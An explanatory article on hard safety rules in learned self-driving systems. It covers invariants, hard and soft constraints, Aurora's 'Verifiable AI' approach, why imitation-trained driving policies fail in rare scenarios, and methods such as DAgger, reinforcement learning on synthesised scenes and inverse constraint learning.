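# Hard Safety Rules in Learned Self-Driving Systems

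## Learned driving policies and safety invariants

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human driver. Its policy is the part that determines what the vehicle does next from what it senses. Engineers once wrote most of the policy by hand, but developers now train much of it on demonstrations, which are recordings of human drivers. The usual training method, imitation learning, adjusts the policy until it reproduces what those drivers did. The policy picks up a good deal of ordinary driving skill that nobody knows how to write down, but it learns far less about rare scenarios, which appear in few or none of the recordings. Some rare scenarios are among the most dangerous a vehicle can meet, so some developers also write explicit rules into the system, such as "never leave the roadway", and require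 the learned part to obey them.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a heavy truck is travelling at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second, when a traffic light 200 metres ahead turns red. At that speed, the truck would reach the junction in ten seconds, and its software repeats the same cycle during that time.

The cycle begins with sensor data. Cameras capture lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures reflected radio waves and works better than the other sensors in rain and fog. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, says in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that its long-range lidar has a range of more than 450 metres, which is about 14 seconds of travel at 70 miles per hour. Perception software merges these measurements into a description of the scene, and localisation software works out where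 the truck is, often using a detailed map. The system then predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds.

The planner uses all this to produce a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, which in this case brings the truck to rest at the stop line. A controller then converts this into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the right commands depend on the vehicle. Aurora's controller, for instance, accounts for the trailer's weight and configuration, as co-founder Sterling Anderson (2024) explains in *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*. Some learned policies skip the trajectory and output steering and braking directly. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), this can produce discontinuous manoeuvres and ties the network to the dynamics of one vehicle.

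Then the cycle repeats with new sensor data. If it runs ten times a second, the truck covers only two metres of each trajectory before a new one replaces it. A rule about where the truck may go therefore has to hold for every trajectory, since any of them might take the truck off the road.

### Three ways to build the cycle

The conventional design gives each stage of the cycle its own module. One team builds the traffic-light detector, another the planner, and each module passes a finished result, such as a box around a pedestrian, to the next. Engineers can test the modules separately and can usually find where something went wrong. Chen and colleagues identify two drawbacks. First, the modules are optimized for different goals, because a detector is scored on its average accuracy at finding objects, while the planner has to keep the drive safe and comfortable. Second, errors in an early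 module carry over into later ones and compound. The planner in such a system has also usually been a large set of hand-written rules, which often fail to cover the many situations that arise on the road.

A single end-to-end network replaces the whole chain, taking in sensor data and producing a trajectory or a set of commands. In 1988, a system named ALVINN already used a small neural network to produce a steering output from camera and laser range finder data. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with what the human driver did and adjusts every part of the network to reduce the difference, so that all of it serves the final task. The design is simple, and it may improve with more data and computing power alone. However, nobody has assigned a meaning to the arrays of numbers between the camera image and the steering angle, so an engineer who wants to forbid leaving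 the roadway will find no variable that represents the roadway.

The third design keeps the joint training and adds intermediate outputs that people can read, such as the state of a traffic light, the position of a cyclist or the edge of the road. Waymo, which carries passengers without drivers, gives a current example in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It describes a model whose components exchange learned numerical representations, with training signals running through all of it. The model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a graph of the road. A separate validation layer on board the vehicle uses such structure to check the trajectories that the learned model generates. Waymo is describing its own product and does not report how often the validation layer intervenes.

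The term "end-to-end" is used in different senses. Chen and colleagues apply it to the third design because training optimises the whole system together. Aurora's co-founder Drew Bagnell (2024) remarks in *AI Transparency* that some authors use it merely to mean that training signals can in principle reach every part, even where the parts are distinct modules with distinct tasks. The label therefore does not show whether a system has readable internal outputs, which determine whether an engineer can attach a rule to it.

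### Invariants, guardrails and constraints

In computer science, an invariant is a property that holds when a program starts and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Invariants can be proved by induction, as a toy program shows. The program keeps a whole number *n* that starts at 0. Each step either adds 1 to *n* or subtracts 1, but it can subtract only when *n* is greater than 0. The claim is that *n* never goes negative.

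At the start *n* = 0, so the claim holds. If *n* ≥ 0 before a step that adds 1, the new value is at least 1. If the step subtracts 1, the condition on subtraction means *n* was at least 1, so the new value is at least 0. Since *n* ≥ 0 at the start and every step preserves this, it holds after any number of steps.

The proof does not depend on how the program chooses between adding and subtracting. A coin toss, a person trying hard to push the counter below zero, or a neural network that nobody understands could make the choice, and *n* would still never go negative. This is a large part of why invariants appeal to people who build learned systems, since the guarantee comes from the condition on the step and nobody has to analyse the learned part. Without the condition, a single subtraction at 0 gives −1, even after a million runs in which no subtraction happened to fall at 0.

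For a vehicle, the step is one pass through the planning cycle, and the property might be "the whole vehicle is on the roadway". This is harder to prove than the counter's property because a truck has momentum. If it is half a metre from the edge and sliding towards it at two metres per second, it is still on the roadway, but no steering input will keep it there. Each cycle must therefore preserve a stronger property, that the truck is on the roadway and still has a manoeuvre available that keeps it there. The program also has the exact value of *n*, whereas the truck has only an estimate of where the road ends. A proof by induction that the truck stays within the estimated edge does not guarantee that it stays on the road if the real edge is a metre closer.

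"Guardrail" is a broader term than "invariant" and covers any explicit mechanism for keeping a learned policy within stated limits, whether or not those limits are certain to hold. A monitor that caught 99 of every 100 forbidden subtractions would be a useful guardrail for the counter, but it would not make "*n* is never negative" an invariant of the program. Emergency braking is also a guardrail, since it prevents many collisions but cannot make "no collision" an invariant. Another driver can still run into a stationary truck.

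A further distinction concerns what a rule does to the choice between trajectories. A hard constraint rules a trajectory out. A soft constraint only makes it costlier. Write *C*(τ) for the ordinary cost of a trajectory τ, covering such things as discomfort and delay, and *g*(τ) for the distance in metres by which the vehicle would overhang the edge of the road, with negative values when it stays inside. The two kinds of planner then solve different problems:

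- hard: minimise *C*(τ) among the trajectories with *g*(τ) ≤ 0;
- soft: minimise *C*(τ) + λ · max(0, *g*(τ)), where λ is the penalty per metre.

Suppose debris lies in the lane and the soft planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Braking hard within the lane scores 40, and swerving one metre over the road edge scores 5 before any penalty for leaving the road. With a penalty of 20 per metre, the swerve totals 25 and the planner leaves the road. Raising the penalty to 50 brings the swerve to 55, so the planner brakes. But in another scene braking might score 80, and the planner would swerve again. Any finite penalty can be outweighed if the alternatives score badly enough. A hard constraint rules out the swerve regardless of how the alternatives score. Sometimes, however, every candidate breaks the rule, and the vehicle needs a fallback, usually a controlled stop.

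A hard constraint applies to one decision, so it does not by itself establish an invariant, which is a claim about the entire drive. To establish the invariant, a developer also has to show that the vehicle starts in a safe state, that an acceptable trajectory or fallback always exists, and that the vehicle actually follows the predicted trajectory.

### Aurora's position: "Verifiable AI"

In June and July 2024, Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and co-founder, and Bagnell published the clearest case for written rules, under the name "Verifiable AI". They argue that engineers should write rules for one part of driving and the system should learn the other, larger part.

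Urmson (2024) argues in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that no simple set of logical statements captures the right decision in some driving situations, so a system has to learn it from expert drivers. Rules for changing lanes on a freeway are easy to specify when the next lane is empty or a vehicle occupies the space. They are harder to specify when the gap is just small enough to crowd the driver behind, who may be slowing down to make room or for some other reason, and the truck's exit may be coming up. Other requirements are straightforward, such as the traffic code's rule that a truck must stop at a red light. Aurora encodes these as invariants instead of hoping that the system will learn the Texas traffic code accurately, and has the system learn the rest.

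Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, gives a different reason for invariants. Many of Aurora's prescribe behaviour in very rare scenarios, where he considers data-driven AI weakest, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate or drivers who run red lights. Expert demonstrations of these may not exist, or the expert may have handled the situation badly because it was new to them. Bagnell uses "invariant" in the computer scientist's sense, and his example is that the system will not leave the roadway. He also keeps the set of written rules small, because other road users need to be able to predict the truck's behaviour from their experience of human drivers, and such behaviour comes mostly from data-driven methods. Aurora's planner generates candidate trajectories and ranks them, applying the more complex requirements at the ranking stage.

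Urmson and Bagnell give reasons that support different rules. Recordings of people stopping at red lights are plentiful, so a shortage of data cannot be the argument for encoding that rule. The argument must be that stopping "nearly always" is not good enough, or that the recorded drivers themselves break the rule. Urmson points to the common habit of rolling through stop signs, which an imitating system would copy. The argument from rarity applies to the wrong-way driver, but it is open to dispute. Waymo describes a learned response to one rare scenario, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes past it are clear. Its system relies on a vision-language model, a network with broad knowledge from outside driving, to signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

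Urmson also predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will patch rules onto the output one failure at a time until the code becomes unmaintainable, and that no system advertised as end-to-end will be so in practice. Aurora also writes rules, but Urmson's objection is to patches added without a framework. He gives no figures for how many patches either approach needs.

All of this is a developer's account of its own product. Urmson and Bagnell name a handful of invariants but publish no full list and no comparison of the same truck with and without them. Bagnell reports that Aurora built and extensively tested its own undifferentiated end-to-end systems, but he gives no results. The product is in commercial use, and Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, counts 10 driverless routes and nearly 440,000 driverless miles by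 the end of June 2026. Those miles were driven with the whole system, so they don't show what the invariants contributed. Edge Case, an engineering firm, reviewed Aurora's safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are acceptably safe, and found it well structured. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* notes that Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he had no part in the review. The published findings cover the argument and a sample of its evidence, and don't address the choice between written and learned rules.

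Aurora has since kept to this position in public, though it uses the word "invariant" less often. Its 2025 safety report repeats the 2024 text on invariants almost word for word, except that it calls the resulting driver "predictable" where Urmson had written "human-like". Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) applies the label "Verifiable AI" to software that builds maps and does not mention invariants. But in *What Will It Take to Make Autonomy Real at Scale?*, an interview from the first half of 2026, Urmson again rejected the black box and asked for guardrails that are "not mutable". He argued that a system merely told not to do something can still do it later, whereas a constraint removes the option. According to TechCrunch's 2026 summary of his view, end-to-end systems are a liability when lives are at stake.

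Whether Aurora is right depends on three questions. Can a policy learn a rule like "never leave the roadway" from demonstrations reliably enough that nobody needs to write it down? What does "roadway" refer to inside the system, given that the software has to compute it from sensors and maps? And what enforces the rule when the learned part's top-ranked trajectory breaks it?

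## Why learned driving is weakest in rare scenarios

A policy trained by imitation stays on the road in ordinary traffic because the drivers it imitates do. It fails mostly in rare scenarios, and four causes contribute: a shortage of examples, errors that compound, shortcuts that work on recordings but not in traffic, and a training objective that measures closeness to the human driver instead of safety. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others.

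### Too few examples

A vehicle might encounter a mattress falling off the car ahead once per million miles. A developer with ten million miles of recordings would then have about ten examples. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, those recordings last 1.2 billion seconds. If each event takes five seconds, the ten examples fill 50 seconds, or one second in every 24 million.

Training minimises the average error over the whole collection. Even if the policy's error on the ten events were 100 times the average, they would contribute only about four millionths of the total. Reducing the error on everything else by 0.1% would lower the total about 240 times as much as eliminating the error on those ten events.

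Developers can give the ten examples extra weight, but a policy can memorise them without learning to handle an eleventh mattress that falls differently. Rarer events may be missing altogether. An event that happens on average once per ten million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in ten million miles of recordings.

However large they are, the recordings also underrepresent danger because their drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out. A driver who sees a child near the kerb slows down early, so the recording shows an uneventful pass at low speed and no example of a car arriving too fast. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale had the same difficulty with *ChauffeurNet* (2018), an early planner trained by imitation. Their data contained no real collisions, so collision avoidance was only implicit in the examples,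 and the researchers did not expect that behaviour to generalise well.

Adding more ordinary driving data helps less in rare scenes than in common ones. *World Engine* (2026) reports a test of policies trained on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. As the amount of data grew, performance in common scenes rose steadily, but the gains in rare scenes levelled off. Further training on ordinary recordings lowered the success rate in rare scenes from 73.7% to 69.6%, though this is a difference of only about a dozen of the 288 test scenes.

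### Errors that compound

A policy trained on recordings learns from the situations that human drivers encountered. Once it drives, its own actions determine what it encounters next. If it drifts half a metre to the right, it reaches a position that few recordings cover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and the drift may grow. The policy's own mistakes can therefore create a rare scenario on an ordinary road.

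Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, later a co-founder of Aurora, put a bound on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the policy errs with probability *e* at each step in the situations the human driver meets, the drive lasts *T* steps, and every step spent in a bad situation costs 1. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first error. An error at the first step then costs *T*, an error at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

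*e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and Bagnell state the bound as *eT*². Take *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten planning cycles per second. The bound is then 10. If each error cost a single step and left no trace, the expected cost would be *eT*, or 0.1.

Much real driving stays far below this upper bound because a car that drifts slightly in a wide lane can usually recover. The bound matters most where recovery is hard, such as when a heavy truck is already close to the edge of a narrow road.

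In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains a policy on demonstrations, then lets the policy drive and records the situations it gets into. An expert gives the right action for each situation. DAgger adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle, so the data include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

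The bound changes to roughly *ueT*, where *e* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one error can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 5, the earlier example gives 0.5 instead of 10. But if the vehicle is too close to the edge for even an expert to save it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

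DAgger is hard to apply to real vehicles. Someone has to supply the right action for many situations that a half-trained policy gets into, and creating those situations on a public road means letting the vehicle drift towards the edge. Developers therefore often simulate the drift in software by shifting the recorded car off its path and training the policy to return. *ChauffeurNet* used altered trajectories like these, which also gave the policy artificial collisions to learn from.

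Training on altered trajectories does not always work. *CCIL* (2023) compares several policies in recorded scenes from Lyft, and in one scene a policy trained this way still drove off the road and did not recover. The paper suggests this happened because cars in the training data that have been going straight nearly always continue straight.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the driver's action well in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. Suppose a policy receives the car's recent speeds along with the camera images. In the recordings, a car close to a stop sign is already slowing down, and a car that is slowing down usually continues to. The policy can therefore match the recordings well by predicting braking from earlier braking, without using the sign. But when the policy drives by itself, no human driver has started to brake, so it may run the sign.

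The car's current speed can mislead a policy too, as Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In recorded driving, a car waiting at a red light is almost always still stopped an instant later, so the policy learns to associate standing still with not accelerating. It then sometimes fails to set off again.

A driving policy can do well in most scenes without any camera or lidar input. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned trajectories in recorded real scenes. A small network that receives only the car's own state, such as its speed, scores 93.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 97.8 for UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system with cameras. The gap is wider for staying within the drivable area, where the benchmark permits driving,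 at 77.3 against 91.9. Training on an average over such scenes does little to make a policy use its sensors, and it then does badly in scenes where the car's past motion is a poor guide to what it should do next.

### A mismatched objective

The usual imitation loss, the quantity that training minimises, measures how far a planned trajectory lies from the one the human drove. Suppose a driver passed a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare. One planned trajectory runs 40 centimetres further from the van than the driver's, and another 40 centimetres closer. Both have a mean squared error of 0.16 square metres, even though the second would hit the van.

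Shang and colleagues make the same point about emergency braking. A plan that lags behind the human's trajectory tends to be safe, while one that runs ahead of it by the same distance may hit the car in front, yet the loss penalises both equally. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a learned planner, also reports that its imitation loss was only weakly sensitive to the edge of the road, especially on narrow roads, and that some planned points fell slightly outside it. It adds a separate penalty for points near or beyond the edge, which amounts to writing a rule into the training.

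This problem matters in proportion to the policy's remaining errors in imitating the driver, and these errors are largest where it has the fewest examples. More recordings can therefore reduce the problem on ordinary roads while leaving it in place in rare scenarios.

On NAVSIM, the human drivers score 100 for staying in the drivable area. The imitation-trained systems with cameras or lidar that Shang and colleagues list score around 92 or 93, which means their trajectories leave the drivable area in about one scene in thirteen. That is far too often for staying inside it to count as an invariant. A rule-based planner scores 99.8, but it receives a perfect description of the scene, which no vehicle has.

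### A test with reshaped roads

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested how much three learned models use the shape of the road. The models predict a vehicle's path over the next three seconds from its previous two seconds of motion, the surrounding vehicles and the lane layout. They do not steer, but they learn from the same kind of recordings as a driving policy, and it is easy to count how often their predictions leave the road.

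The scenes came from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. The researchers bent the road ahead of the vehicle with simple formulas that produced a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. To keep the result drivable, they applied the physical limit on cornering speed, √(μgR), where μ is road friction, g is gravity and R is the radius of the bend. With their friction value of 0.7, a bend with a 50-metre radius allows about 18.5 metres per second, or 41 miles per hour. If the recorded vehicle was going too fast for the new bend, they slowed its past motion. They then ran a 60-round search for the version of each scene that put the most forecast points off the road.

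In the original scenes, the three models forecast at least one off-road point in 1% to 2% of cases, and errors in the dataset's maps caused over 90% of those. In the reshaped scenes, the rates were 63%, 66% and 82%. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed at 0% throughout, which confirms that the bent roads were drivable.

These are worst-case rates, since a scene counts as a failure if the model fails on any of the road shapes tried. With the mildest bending, one of the models, LaneGCN, failed in 8% of scenes instead of 66%. But Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads with similar bends, and found real places where LaneGCN's forecast left the road.

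They suspect that models make little use of the map because, in most recorded scenes, a vehicle's past motion is enough to show where it is going. When the road is bent, past motion no longer shows this. After they retrained LaneGCN with reshaped scenes added, it still failed on 46% of reshaped scenes, down from 66%, and was no less accurate on the original scenes.

All three models date from 2020, so their failure rates can't be taken as those of current systems. Two years after the test, *CCIL* still described an off-road failure, and five years after it, *DRIFT* reported planned points that were occasionally and slightly outside the road. This suggests that the weakness has become milder but has not gone away.

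### A test that stages each hazard twice

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a newer test that covers complete driving systems. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA hazard of the kind the systems trained on. The other keeps the place, the traffic and the destination but changes one thing about the hazard. The test is closed-loop, so a system's steering and braking affect the situations it faces next.

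Some of the 17 kinds of change affect only appearance or layout, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the warning sign from a construction site. Others require behaviour that is rare in the standard training data, such as waiting when both lanes are blocked. A run succeeds if the system completes the whole route without a serious error.

| System | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
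|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | one camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

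The success rate of the seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. A combined score that also reflects driving quality fell by 16.3%.

These averages cover a wide range. The combined score of the four strongest learned systems fell by 7.2% when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, by 33.6% when they had to steer around it, and by 53.6% when the situation called for new behaviour. Irrelevant objects beside the road did little to lower the score.

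Individual failures are more informative than the averages. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at construction sites but 0 when the traffic cones were removed, even though the large warning sign remained. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain the failure. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed. SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs in which pedestrians were walking along its lane, and the text it produced often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the systems rely on associations, such as between a construction sign and a lane change, instead of reasoning directly about drivable space. Such a policy may stay on the road for thousands of miles without having learned anything that corresponds to "never leave the roadway".

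The last row of the table is not a fair comparison between written rules and learned driving. The rule-based driver had exact information from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, partly to check that each one was solvable. The learned systems had trained on a simulator with a small set of objects and situations. A company with a large fleet has far more varied data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator.

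### The case for learning all of it

Developers who want their systems to learn all of driving accept that rare scenarios are the hard part, but they say hand-written rules handle them no better. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in a 2025 post on X that human values are very hard to put into code and easier to learn from data. In his example, a large puddle covers the lane, and the oncoming lane is visibly empty for a long way. Entering the oncoming lane is normally dangerous, but a person would see at once that here it is better than driving through the puddle. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would prevent this, and an exception for puddles would need conditions on depth, visibility and speed, each with its own exceptions.

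In *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, a British developer, argue that hand-engineered systems are brittle and hard to extend to new places, whereas a learned system can improve with more data. Urmson instead expects patched end-to-end systems to be the ones nobody can maintain.

Rare scenarios are also a problem for rules, because somebody has to foresee a situation before writing a rule for it. The rule-based driver in *Fail2Drive*, for example, needed new rules for the new scenarios. A broad rule such as "never leave the roadway" has less of this problem, because it applies whatever the reason for leaving.

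The shortage of examples also depends partly on fleet size. A million customer cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover ten billion miles, enough for 10,000 examples of the event that occurred ten times in the smaller collection. When customers take over from the system, the recordings also show a human correcting a situation that the policy got into. This is close to the data DAgger requires, so it helps with some of the compounding error. A large fleet does little about shortcuts or the objective, and it would still record only ten examples a year of an event that happens once per billion miles.

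### Reinforcement learning on synthesised events

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and training favours those that earn a high reward, is the more ambitious remedy. A policy cannot safely practise collisions on public roads, so *World Engine* builds the practice scenes from recordings. *World Engine* first trained a policy by imitation on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes, then simulated the policy's plans in the recorded scenes and picked out 5,340 in which the policy hit something, left the road or came close to failing.

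Next, they reconstructed these scenes in three dimensions from the camera and lidar data, so software could render the camera view from new positions. A second learned model varied the behavior of the other vehicles, such as by making one cut in sharply. They then trained the policy on its own drives through these variations. The reward accounted for collisions, staying in the drivable area, progress and comfort. A penalty for straying far from the original policy preserved its ordinary driving skills.

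The test used 288 rare scenes from separate recordings, each four seconds long. The policy completed 88.9% of them without colliding or leaving the road, up from 73.7%, so failures fell from about 76 scenes to 32. The researchers had chosen scenes where baseline models tend to fail, which makes any retrained model look better. However, post-training on recorded rare scenes, without the synthesised ones, left the rate at 73.4%, so the selection cannot account for the gain. Simply replaying synthesised scenes raised the rate to 87.2%, but the score for progress along the route fell from 46.7 to 32.5, so that policy seems to have become safer partly by covering less distance.

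The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, whose base model had trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. In 643 simulated tests with vehicles cutting in, collisions fell by 45.5%. In a separate set of rare interactions, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. Ordinary driving also improved. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the retrained system needed no human intervention and the original needed one. That difference could be due to chance, so the evidence for improvement comes mainly from the simulated tests.

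This approach addresses more of the causes than any other. The synthesised variations address rarity, and closed-loop practice addresses compounding error because the policy experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. The reward addresses the mismatched objective, since a collision is now penalised more than a harmless deviation of the same size. *Raw2Drive*, a separate project, claims that reinforcement learning can also mitigate shortcuts. That is plausible, because a policy that brakes only when it is already braking will run the simulated stop sign and lose reward. A policy could also learn new shortcuts from flaws in the simulator. *World Engine* acknowledges that its rendered images get worse as the car strays from the recorded path, so they may be poor when a car is leaving the road, since it has often strayed far by then.

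The method finds only kinds of failure that already occur in the recordings, so it cannot address a type of hazard that nobody has recorded. People also still define the reward by hand, and one of its terms covers staying in the drivable area. That rule now applies during training rather than in the vehicle, so it influences the policy but does not guarantee that the policy will follow it.

Learned simulators can also suffer from the shortage of rare events in driving data. *AD-R1* (2025) describes models trained only on safe driving to predict how a scene will unfold. Given an unsafe trajectory, they predicted an implausibly safe outcome in which obstacles vanished. A policy trained in such a simulator could hit obstacles without consequence. *AD-R1* adds synthesised collisions and road departures to the simulator's training data, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*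 adds videos of real accidents.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model trained on non-driving data that includes horses, mattresses and flooded streets may not need a driving example of each. Waymo's response to a burning vehicle is based on this idea, but the approach has had mixed results so far. On *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo's combined score fell by 23.1%, more than the average for the learned systems. Orion's fell by only 7.7%, but it had succeeded on barely half of the familiar routes to begin with.

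*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports a harder test of two newer Nvidia models, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. Without extra training on such events, the models collided in 58.8% and 61.1% of them, respectively. These percentages could come from as few as 17 or 18 events per model, so they are rough estimates. Still, the results suggest that recognising a strange object and driving safely around it are separate skills. Models still learn to drive around such objects largely from demonstrations. Broad knowledge of the world does not correct compounding error or a mismatched objective unless the developer also changes how the model learns to drive.

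## Inferring a rule from human driving

Imitation and reinforcement learning both produce a policy, but an engineer cannot identify a rule by inspecting the policy or enforce the rule separately. Recordings of human driving may still contain evidence of the rule. If drivers consistently pass up a quicker path, something is probably stopping them, and an algorithm can try to infer what it is. Researchers call this inverse constraint learning.

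### Explaining the paths drivers pass up

The method starts from demonstrations and a reward, which scores how well a trajectory serves the driver's purpose, such as arriving sooner. It then searches for the forbidden positions or actions that best explain why drivers did not take higher-scoring trajectories. An early version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), generates trajectories that score higher than the recorded ones and infers that each passes through something unsafe.

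Usually many different prohibitions would explain the same choice. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked them with a probability model. A driver under no constraints takes trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), where *R* is the reward, so better trajectories are likelier but the best one is not certain. A set of constraints *C* removes the trajectories that break it and leaves the others in the same proportions:

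*P*(τ | *C*) = exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*(*C*) if τ obeys *C*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over all trajectories that obey *C*. For *N* independent demonstrations the probabilities multiply, which gives

*P*(demonstrations | *C*) = exp(*R*(τ₁) + … + *R*(τ_N)) / *Z*(*C*)^*N*,

provided that every demonstration obeys *C*. The numerator does not depend on *C*, so the likeliest constraints are those with the smallest *Z*(*C*). They forbid as much as possible of what drivers would otherwise have tended to do, without forbidding anything the drivers did.

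Suppose a driver can take a bend in three ways. Cutting across the verge scores −1, staying in the lane at normal speed scores −2, and staying in the lane at a crawl scores −3. With no constraint, a driver takes the lane at normal speed 24% of the time. If the verge is off limits, this rises to 73%. If ten recorded drivers all take the lane at normal speed, that result is about 57,000 times more likely with the ban than without it, so the algorithm infers that the verge is forbidden.

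Banning the crawl as well makes the ten recordings another 23 times more likely, although crawling is harmless. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends up banning everything absent from the demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore considers only simple constraints, each on a single location, action or feature. It adds them one at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stops when the next would improve it by less than a set threshold.

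Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it found matched true ones, but it missed a ban on one diagonal move that the simulated travellers had no reason to make. The researchers then applied it to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method located the obstacle but marked only part of it, and it wrongly marked three other squares. With a lower threshold, it might have marked the rest of the obstacle, but it would have risked marking more squares wrongly.

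### A constraint learned from real traffic

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, applied the idea to vehicles filmed by drones on highways and at intersections and roundabouts. Their system learns a function φ that scores each step a vehicle takes from one moment to the next. It models the probability of a step as proportional to exp(−φ), so steps that human drivers often take get a low score. A planner then looks for a fast trajectory on which φ never exceeds 0.05. The planner also has hand-written limits, including a top speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and a gap of at least ten metres to the vehicle ahead. Geng and colleagues call the learned constraint "soft" because it reflects drivers' habits, although the planner applies it as a cut-off.

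They trained the system on most of one intersection recording with 384 vehicles, and tested it on that recording and three others. The table gives the violation rates for the convex planner, the type DRIVE uses.

| Recording | Learned constraint | Speed and motion limits | Ten-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection used for training | 0.00% | 3.92% | 1.18% |
| Second intersection recording | 0.08% | 5.84% | 3.31% |
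| Roundabout | 0.00% | 3.34% | 4.70% |
| Highway | 0.00% | 3.62% | 4.58% |

The headline violation rate of 0.0% comes from the first column, where the same learned constraint is used to guide the planner and to measure violations. The three rival planners also scored 0.00% there on the first recording. Geng and colleagues' planner broke the hand-written limits, which have a meaning outside the system, several percent of the time. They claim the lowest average violation rate of all the methods, but for the first recording they report 1.81% for the convex planner and 1.64% for a rival trained by reinforcement learning.

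Another problem is that φ measures how common a step is. Swerving hard around a falling mattress and driving onto the verge are both uncommon. A planner that rejects uncommon steps may well reject the right manoeuvre in a rare scenario, where a good rule would be most useful.

### Several rules fit the same recordings

Suppose no recorded car ever comes within 0.3 metres of the kerb. The recordings then fit "never leave the roadway", but they fit "keep 0.3 metres from the kerb" and "drivers dislike rough surfaces" just as well. These explanations make different predictions only in situations that nobody recorded:

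| Situation | "Never leave the roadway" | "Keep 0.3 m from the kerb" | "Drivers dislike rough surfaces" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris leaves a gap that runs 0.1 m from the kerb | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| A dropped kerb leads to a smooth footpath past a queue | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Roadworks have left the lane itself rough | allowed | allowed | avoided |

More recordings of the same kind will not distinguish "never leave the roadway" from "keep 0.3 metres from the kerb", and the maximum-likelihood formula favours the second, which is the wrong rule. The second rule forbids everything the first does, plus a strip of road. If any attractive trajectory runs through that strip, the stricter rule has the smaller *Z*(*C*) and therefore the higher likelihood.

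The method takes the reward as given, and drivers' dislike of rough surfaces belongs in that reward. If the engineer leaves it out, the algorithm will wrongly infer that driving on rough ground is prohibited.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty of choosing between two constraints that differ only in situations the expert never enters. They propose collecting demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint. Buses, for example, pull in right against the kerb, which rules out the 0.3-metre rule but not the roadway rule. Ruling out the dislike of rough surfaces is harder, because it requires demonstrations from drivers who had a strong reason to use a smooth footpath and still stayed off it.

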